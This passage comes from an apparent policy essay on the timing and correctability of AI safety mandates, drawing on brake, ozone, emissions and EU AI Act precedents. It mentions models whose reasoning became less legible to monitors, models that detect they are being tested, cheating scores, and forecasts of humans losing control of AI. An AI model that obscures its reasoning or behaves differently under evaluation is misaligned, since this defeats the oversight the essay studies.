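Both repeal times in the example are realistic. A court struck down the main requirements of the 1975 truck brake rule after about three years, and Congress kept its scrubber requirement for 13 years before changing its approach. The table also shows why a short trial can be a good reason to wait. If evidence will arrive in a year, acting now gains only one year of benefit but still risks the full harm of a mistaken rule that is slow to repeal.

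The model leaves out some costs of a rule that works. If the rule locks in the required design and keeps out a better one, the government loses something even when it was right about the technique. If that loss totals $10 million, the gain from success falls from $30 million to $20 million, and with a 12-year repeal *p* must exceed about 0.71. A failed rule can also do harm after its repeal, as happened when American suppliers abandoned antilock brakes for trucks.

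The model also assumes that evidence arrives on the same date whether or not the government requires the technique. Sometimes only a mandate would produce it, because developers otherwise have no reason to run the technique or publish the results. If evidence would take ten years without a rule, *T* is 10 and the threshold with a 12-year repeal falls to about 0.32. But a mandate that covers everyone at once can make evidence harder to get, because it leaves researchers without the kind of comparison group they had for stability control.

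A government can often choose something between a full mandate and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and compares deploying it now, waiting, and running a limited pilot. The pilot costs something, but the company learns from it and can still decide later. Ruckelshaus's stricter California limits worked similarly, since carmakers would learn to mass-produce converters without committing every factory to them. A legislator could likewise require a new monitor for one kind of AI agent first, then compare the results with those for agents without it.

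### The value of waiting

A rule can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. Suppose the technique in the example would be useful for 20 years and has an even chance of working, and the requirement would take 12 years to repeal if the technique failed. Requiring it now has an expected benefit of half of $200 million minus half of $48 million, or $76 million. A government that waited three years for the evidence would lose three years of possible benefit but avoid the $48 million loss if the technique failed. Its expected benefit would be half of $170 million, or $85 million, which is $9 million more than requiring the technique now.

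Economists call the benefit of waiting an option value, because a government that waits keeps the option to act once it knows more. Waiting has this value only if the new information could change the decision, so officials who would require the technique regardless of the evidence would gain nothing by waiting for it.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models a policy that has sunk, or unrecoverable, costs and prevents irreversible damage. The sunk costs are a reason to wait, and the damage is a reason to act. The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy the reason to wait, which includes the political difficulty of changing a rule, is often the stronger of the two. For AI, the reason to wait would probably be mostly political. Sunk costs are often modest, because a developer can turn off a filter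 much more easily than a power company can recover the cost of a scrubber, but a law requiring the filter may still be hard to repeal.

Whether to wait also depends on how quickly we learn about the danger. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that in climate policy, waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. By this reasoning, waiting for more evidence about an AI danger is a poor choice if the danger will arrive first.

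### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem of timing in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers often cite this dilemma but neglect his suggestions for dealing with it. Collingridge recommended choices that keep options open and let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. In the model above, those are choices with a low *f* and a short *k*.

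A possible example in AI is the new design that made GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful to monitors. Before any leading model used that design, a legislator could have acted to keep models' reasoning legible, but hardly anyone could have said how much legibility mattered. If most developers adopt the design and build their products around it, everyone may understand the harm of losing legible reasoning, but restoring it could mean giving up much of what the models can do.

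Safety rules can become entrenched in the same way, as when suppliers of antilock truck brakes opposed any delay. A law that required one type of AI monitor would create companies that sell it and inspectors trained to check it, who would have reasons to defend it after a better one appeared. The dilemma is therefore a reason to act early on the technology and to choose carefully how to act.

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is real but rarely hopeless. Governments have done fairly well when a new product caused harm in a familiar way. They allowed millions of dirty cars on the road before requiring cleaner ones, but once they understood the pollution, they could usually control it. They have also managed the risk of some rare disasters well, as in aviation, by building in several layers of protection. He accepts that the first pattern counts as success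 only if the environment can tolerate the damage long enough for governments to catch up.

Parson puts AI in a harder group, with genetic engineering and other technologies so broad that the risks depend on what people do with them. A single rule for "AI" may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He thinks governments may have to impose controls on such technologies before they know exactly which ones they want, provided that officials can tighten or loosen them later. That is reasonable for dangers that might arrive suddenly, though he acknowledges that it gives technical agencies a good deal of power.

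### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI when it might do irreversible harm. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

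A sector should switch when

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × the loss if that happens.

The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that if one is, it will take an average of 20 years to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

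In their example, half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

There are two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. It would do more damage in a disaster, and its benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. But if a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

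Private companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government can do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman present all of this as a first attempt, and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. An AI safety technique is meant to prevent misuse, so a good one may be worth requiring early even if society should adopt AI itself slowly.

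The least realistic assumption is probably that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that they learn only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. Someone who ignored learning would use it only if the chance of harm was below one third. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, so people can stop before the second if it is. Without discounting, this makes trying it worthwhile up to a one-half chance of harm.

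If people cannot stop using a technology once they adopt it, adoption should be more cautious. With the same numbers, full adoption at once is best only if the chance of harm is 20% or less, and at somewhat higher chances it is better to start with partial use. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn about harms, and each side is probably right about some harms. People who use a chatbot can discover that it gives bad legal advice, but researchers can study whether a model knows how to make a pathogen without releasing the model.

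*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It finds that when a regulator does not know what a company knows or wants, the best guaranteed result comes from limiting how quickly the company can scale up a technology and adjusting that limit as the regulator learns more. The company can still go more slowly if it has private reasons for concern. For this to work, the regulator must be able to measure scale and adjust the limit promptly, which may be harder in practice than in the mathematics.

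### Catastrophe and the pace of AI

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. At the high end, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. It estimates that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. It proposes, as an example, that no leading company should create more than a 1% risk of such a catastrophe in any month. A single company at that limit would create a risk of about 16% over 18 months.

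Critics of regulation consider such dangers too remote to justify rules now. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because regulation would hold back "extraordinary benefits". On this view, rules should wait until regulators know more. But the paper notes that under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. For an estimate between the extremes, Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%. They also cite a forecast that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth, which gives an idea of what excessive caution could cost.

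The simple model shows how these beliefs affect a decision about a safety technique. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, a thousand times the technique's ordinary yearly benefit. That figure is far too low for a disaster that ended civilisation, but it is enough to show the effect. As before, evidence takes three years and repeal takes 12. The table gives the lowest probability of success that justifies acting now. The last column assumes that a technique that fails makes a catastrophe more likely by the same amount, because developers trust it and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

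| Change in the yearly chance of catastrophe | A working technique reduces it | A failed one also increases it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.13 | 0.79 |

Someone who fears a catastrophe should therefore be quick to require a technique that adds to existing precautions, such as a filter for weapons advice. They should be slower to require one that developers would treat as permission to release a more dangerous model.

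Fast AI progress can lower both the threshold and *p*. If the dangerous period lasts only 18 months, a three-year study will finish too late to help, and a bad rule can do only 18 months of harm before the outcome is settled. *T* and *k* are then both 1.5 years and cancel out, so in the original example the threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.29. But fast progress can also reduce *p* by making techniques obsolete sooner.

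More time also helps only if developers use it well. Dario Amodei argues that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's figures to estimate what a one-year delay could achieve. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for this research, and the research were as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months.

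The company would have 30 months, which is the 18 it would have taken at full speed plus the year's delay. It could stay within the limit only if safety research was at least 57% as productive as assumed, and probably somewhat more, because developing the model would also take computing power. In the version where Gan finds that a company could keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

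Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario uses one group's judgements rather than data. Even so, it shows that both sides' arguments for delay depend on research that may not happen. Critics of regulation who want to wait for better evidence need someone to produce it, and supporters of a slowdown need researchers to develop techniques that work in the extra months. Someone who expects very fast progress has good reason to require safety research and testing soon, but less reason to write a particular monitor into law.

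## Whether a mandate can be corrected once it is made

A bad rule does less harm if officials can correct it quickly. As the earlier worked example showed, a legislator can also act on weaker evidence when a failed rule would last three years instead of 12. Legislators have tried several ways to correct a rule without repealing it.

### Expert review in the ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

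The treaty contains a procedure for changing its schedules. Expert panels report to the member countries at least every four years, and one of them, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies substitutes. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, countries have asked the panel, for example, whether new propellants for inhalers are available, technically feasible, economically viable and safe. The members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to change the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

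The members soon used both procedures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025) recounts that they tightened the schedules in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992, and added more chemicals each time. Within five years, the requirement for industrial countries had gone from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by January 1996.

A ban without exceptions would have been an early error for people with asthma, because their inhalers used CFCs to deliver the drug and manufacturers had not yet replaced the CFCs. The members therefore allowed exemptions for essential uses. According to UNEP's report of the Copenhagen meeting, producers could make more of a chemical under an exemption only if users took all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks and recycling could not supply enough.

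An exemption can also remove the pressure to find a substitute. According to UNEP, the members later decided to stop authorising CFCs for any developed country that had not filed a plan to phase out CFC inhalers for salbutamol, a common asthma drug. Some exemptions still existed in 2014, 18 years after the deadline, but covered only a small part of the original use.

The treaty also had a side effect that its members needed to correct. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty had never required HFCs, so manufacturers were free to replace them, but the members did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016.

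This is the best example of a rule that experts helped to adjust, but its circumstances were favourable. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) points out that companies innovated partly because they expected to develop new compounds that would work in existing air conditioners. Member countries have also been unusually willing to agree. According to UNEP, delegates heard in July 2026 that a vote on one committee's membership would be the first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's 40-year history.

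A similar panel could review AI monitors every year and recommend which ones a law should accept. Many of the people best qualified to serve on it work for the companies the law would regulate, so the panel would also need outside researchers with access to closed models.

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990 California ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars that produced no exhaust. These cars had to make up 2% of the new cars they sold in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, which were expensive and could not go far between charges.

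The state's air board reviewed the mandate every two years and repeatedly weakened it. In 1996 it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and the carmakers agreed to put some demonstration electric cars on the road. In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars count towards part of the 10%. In 2001 it required only 2% to come from cars with no exhaust and gave more credit to hybrids. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the next year the board let companies comply by building a small number of fuel-cell cars instead. In 2012 the board made the mandate much stricter, setting quotas that it expected to bring electric and similar cars to about 15% of sales by 2025.

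Hart calls the original rule "a good example of overreach" because carmakers could not build cars that met it at a reasonable price. He also cites the transport researcher Daniel Sperling's view that the rule led to ten years of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles.

Supporters answer that the mandate prepared the later market. It kept some engineers working on batteries and electric motors, and its credits rewarded hybrids. Companies that sold more electric cars than required could also sell their spare credits to companies that fell short. Tesla earned a good deal of money from these credit sales in its early years, and its first quarterly profit, in 2013, depended on them. By 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids.

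Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different periods. The mandate failed as a deadline, since electric cars did not reach a 10% share in California until around 2021. Much of the battery progress that made electric cars practical also came from laptops and mobile phones, which the mandate did not affect. But because the state revised the rule instead of repealing it, the credit system was already in place when Tesla had cars to sell.

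The revisions kept the harm from the early error fairly small, since no carmaker had to stop selling petrol cars in 1998. But they were unfair to any company that had taken the first quotas seriously. General Motors spent heavily on an electric car, the EV1, and the state then excused rivals that had done less. The judges in the 1973 exhaust case had feared the same result for Ford.

### Minimums set by the best performers

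A rule can also take its standard from what the best companies already do. Before 1990 the EPA had to decide on a safe level for each toxic air pollutant, and in twenty years it had set limits for only seven. Congress then listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to set limits for each type of plant instead. The limit for existing plants has to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five if there are fewer than 30 plants of that type. New plants have to match the best similar plant. The agency may set a stricter limit if the cost is reasonable, but it can't set a weaker one because of cost.

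This protects against one kind of early error, because some plants already meet the standard. But like most rules that follow existing technology, it gives firms little reason to invent anything better. Hart cites rules on chlorine in paper-making as an example.

The EPA's limits for brick kilns show what can happen when such a minimum has to be corrected. The agency set the limits in 2003, and many owners installed pollution controls. In 2007 a court struck down the rule because the agency had not calculated the minimums properly. By the time the agency finished a replacement in 2015, the kilns with the new controls were among the best performers, so they helped make the minimum stricter. The industry complained that it was being penalized for having obeyed a rule that turned out to be unlawful. The kilns did become cleaner, but owners learned that complying early could raise the standard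 for everyone.

For AI, a regulator could apply the best-five method to the eight cheating scores listed earlier. The average of the best five, 3.6%, would be the limit until the next round of tests. Officials would not have to guess what is possible, and the limit would fall as models improved. But there are so few frontier developers that 12% of them is less than one company. One developer's unusual design could set the standard for all the others, and three of the five best scores might come from one company's models. A company could also train its models to do well on the test so that the limit would be harder for its rivals to meet.

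### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These systems include those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law.

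The standards were late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed them up (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that several countries had not yet chosen an enforcement body.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards or other help were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a parliamentary briefing, that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. In July, less than a month before the first duties were due to start, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted those dates.

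| | Original start | Commission's proposal | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as AI for hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that help is ready, and by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirms that help is ready, and by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't sensibly prepare for duties whose details nobody has written. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

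Opponents reply that the right response to the late standards was to finish them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several campaign groups, says that people affected by AI in workplaces, health care and policing will wait longer for the promised protections. It also objects that the EU changed the law without a proper impact assessment. Niestadt confirms that the Commission did no separate assessment, on the grounds that the changes were "technical in nature".

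The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be at least partly objective, but asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. This was sensible, because the lack of a standard for testing accuracy is no reason to postpone a simple duty to inform people.

The postponement will also have effects after the new dates pass, because a company that sells a high-risk system before the duties start can go on selling that type of system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring stand-alone systems to market under this exception. Software changes often, so many systems may lose the exception before long, but companies will have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system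 safer.

The same regulation made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes general image generators that could foreseeably create such images and lack adequate safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. That test can become stricter as filters improve, without a new law, though companies and officials will have to argue about what the state of the art is.

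### Who controls the trigger

The dispute over fixed dates matters for any rule whose start depends on something else being ready. Small businesses wanted the duties tied to the standards, so that they would not have to comply before they knew how. The data protection authorities questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies could also have had less time than they expected, because the Commission could have started the countdown early. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls this "a moving target".

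A bigger problem is that regulated companies help to write the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the bodies that write the AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. If the legal duties apply only once the standards are finished, a company on the committee can postpone its own duties by raising further objections. Carmakers had a similar advantage under California's two-device rule of the 1960s.

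The Commission's final dates would have limited this advantage. Legislators could remove more of it by providing that, if the industry's standard is not ready by a certain date, a version written under the Commission's oversight applies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung and a fellow academic, Shaw, want the Commission to oversee the technical rules for politically disputed digital products, in the form of "common specifications".

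Fixed dates are clearer, but they don't make anyone finish the standards. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Many AI laws apply only to models above a certain size, to spare small developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. It would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. When legislators debated the bill in 2024, roughly the same models met both thresholds.

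But computing is getting cheaper. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that rate, about 28% a year, the cost would drop below $100 million within a year and a half. By 2029, a developer could use about 3.2 × 10²⁶ calculations before reaching $100 million and coming under the law. The bill let a state agency revise the calculation threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million threshold could change only with inflation.

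As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on calculations alone starts to cover smaller companies, and as training methods improve, it also misses models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could in three years match a model trained today with 10²⁶ calculations, using an eighth as many. The rule would then apply to an inefficiently trained model from a small company and miss a more dangerous one from a skilled competitor.

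An early draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by also covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed the clause under political pressure. The EU's AI Act is easier to correct. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can change that number and can add individual models below it. The number then serves as a simple first check, and officials decide the difficult cases.

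### Duties that start at a defined ability

An if-then rule applies a duty when a model reaches a defined ability, however much its training cost. A law might require a developer to run biology filters and have outsiders attack them once its model outscores human experts on a test of practical virology. GPT-6.2 Astra has already done so, so the duty would apply to it now.

If a mandate requires safeguards only after tests find dangerous abilities, an early error in it costs little until then. If those abilities arrive later than legislators expected, developers of harmless models pay for the tests but not for the safeguards. If they arrive sooner, the safeguards become mandatory without another vote.

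Several companies already have voluntary versions. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against weapons misuse for its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A law could do the same by applying the duty unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold.

The weak point of a conditional mandate is the test that triggers it, because developers may test badly on purpose and models may detect that they are being tested. Outside testers reduce deliberate bad testing more than they reduce the risk of detection. A single test score is also a crude measure of danger, so the law would need officials who can replace a test once it stops being informative.

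An if-then rule can also fail because its condition, written years ahead, may be met before anyone has a safeguard that works. The government would then have to choose between stopping the model and waiving the rule. Anthropic faced a version of this choice over its promise to pause training, and dropped the promise. Legislators could lower the risk by requiring developers to try out safeguards on less capable models before compliance depends on them.

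### Licensed private regulators

Governments could leave the choice of technique to specialist companies, as Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that have shown their methods can achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, and the government would audit the outcomes and could suspend or revoke a licence.

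Private regulators could make early errors much less damaging. One that required a poor monitor could replace it without waiting for a legislature, and in the meantime only its own clients would be using it. If another regulator required a different monitor, the government could compare the two groups of clients, as researchers compared cars with and without stability control. Clark and Hadfield also expect the prospect of profit to draw safety researchers from AI companies to businesses that build tools for regulating those companies.

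Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition among private regulators is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that, with only about five leading developers in the United States. A private regulator that lost one of them as a client could lose a fifth of its market or more, so it would be under great pressure to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments, and the banks selling the investments paid their fees.

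The government could assign regulators to developers instead of letting developers choose, but that would remove most of the competition the proposal depends on. The proposal also requires the government to measure outcomes, which is feasible for car accidents but very difficult for a catastrophe that has not happened. It would probably suit the thousands of companies that use AI in ordinary products better than the few that train frontier models.

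### Lobbying for delay

Critics say adjustable rules give companies a reason to spend money on lobbying instead of complying. AlgorithmWatch makes this argument about the EU, warning that companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

A company can have a large incentive to delay a rule. Suppose complying would cost it $10 million a year, and a campaign for a two-year delay would cost $1 million. Success would save the company $20 million, so the campaign is worth paying for if it has more than a 5% chance of working. If a weaker standard that costs $7 million a year to meet stayed in force during the delay, success would save only $6 million, and the chance would have to exceed about 17%.

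But rigid rules do not remove the incentive. Hart notes that American companies can also fight regulators in courts and legislatures, and Congress postponed the exhaust limits it had written into the 1970 law. He finds that companies are more likely to innovate when they expect such appeals to fail and the rules to get stricter over time. Scheduled reviews can create both expectations if they usually tighten the rule, as they did for CFCs.

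Companies that have already invested in meeting a mandate may lobby against delaying it. Makers of refrigeration equipment, expecting limits on HFCs, budgeted $5 billion over ten years for replacements, and in 2018 an industry report called for a "firm timetable" to protect that investment. An AI law could give developers a similar reason to support it by letting those that meet a standard early sell credits to those that don't, as Tesla did with other carmakers. Credits would be reasonable for a harm that adds up across many models, but not for one that a single careless developer could cause.

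The strongest protection is probably to make some changes easier than others. Officials could accept a better monitor or replace an outdated test within weeks, since this changes only how developers reach a given level of safety. They could have to publish evidence from outside the industry and keep an interim standard in force if they want to postpone a date or lower the level. The EPA did this with exhaust limits in 1973, but NHTSA has not proposed to do so with automatic braking. Such conditions bind only officials. A legislature can still postpone its own law, as the EU did within eight months of the Commission's proposal.
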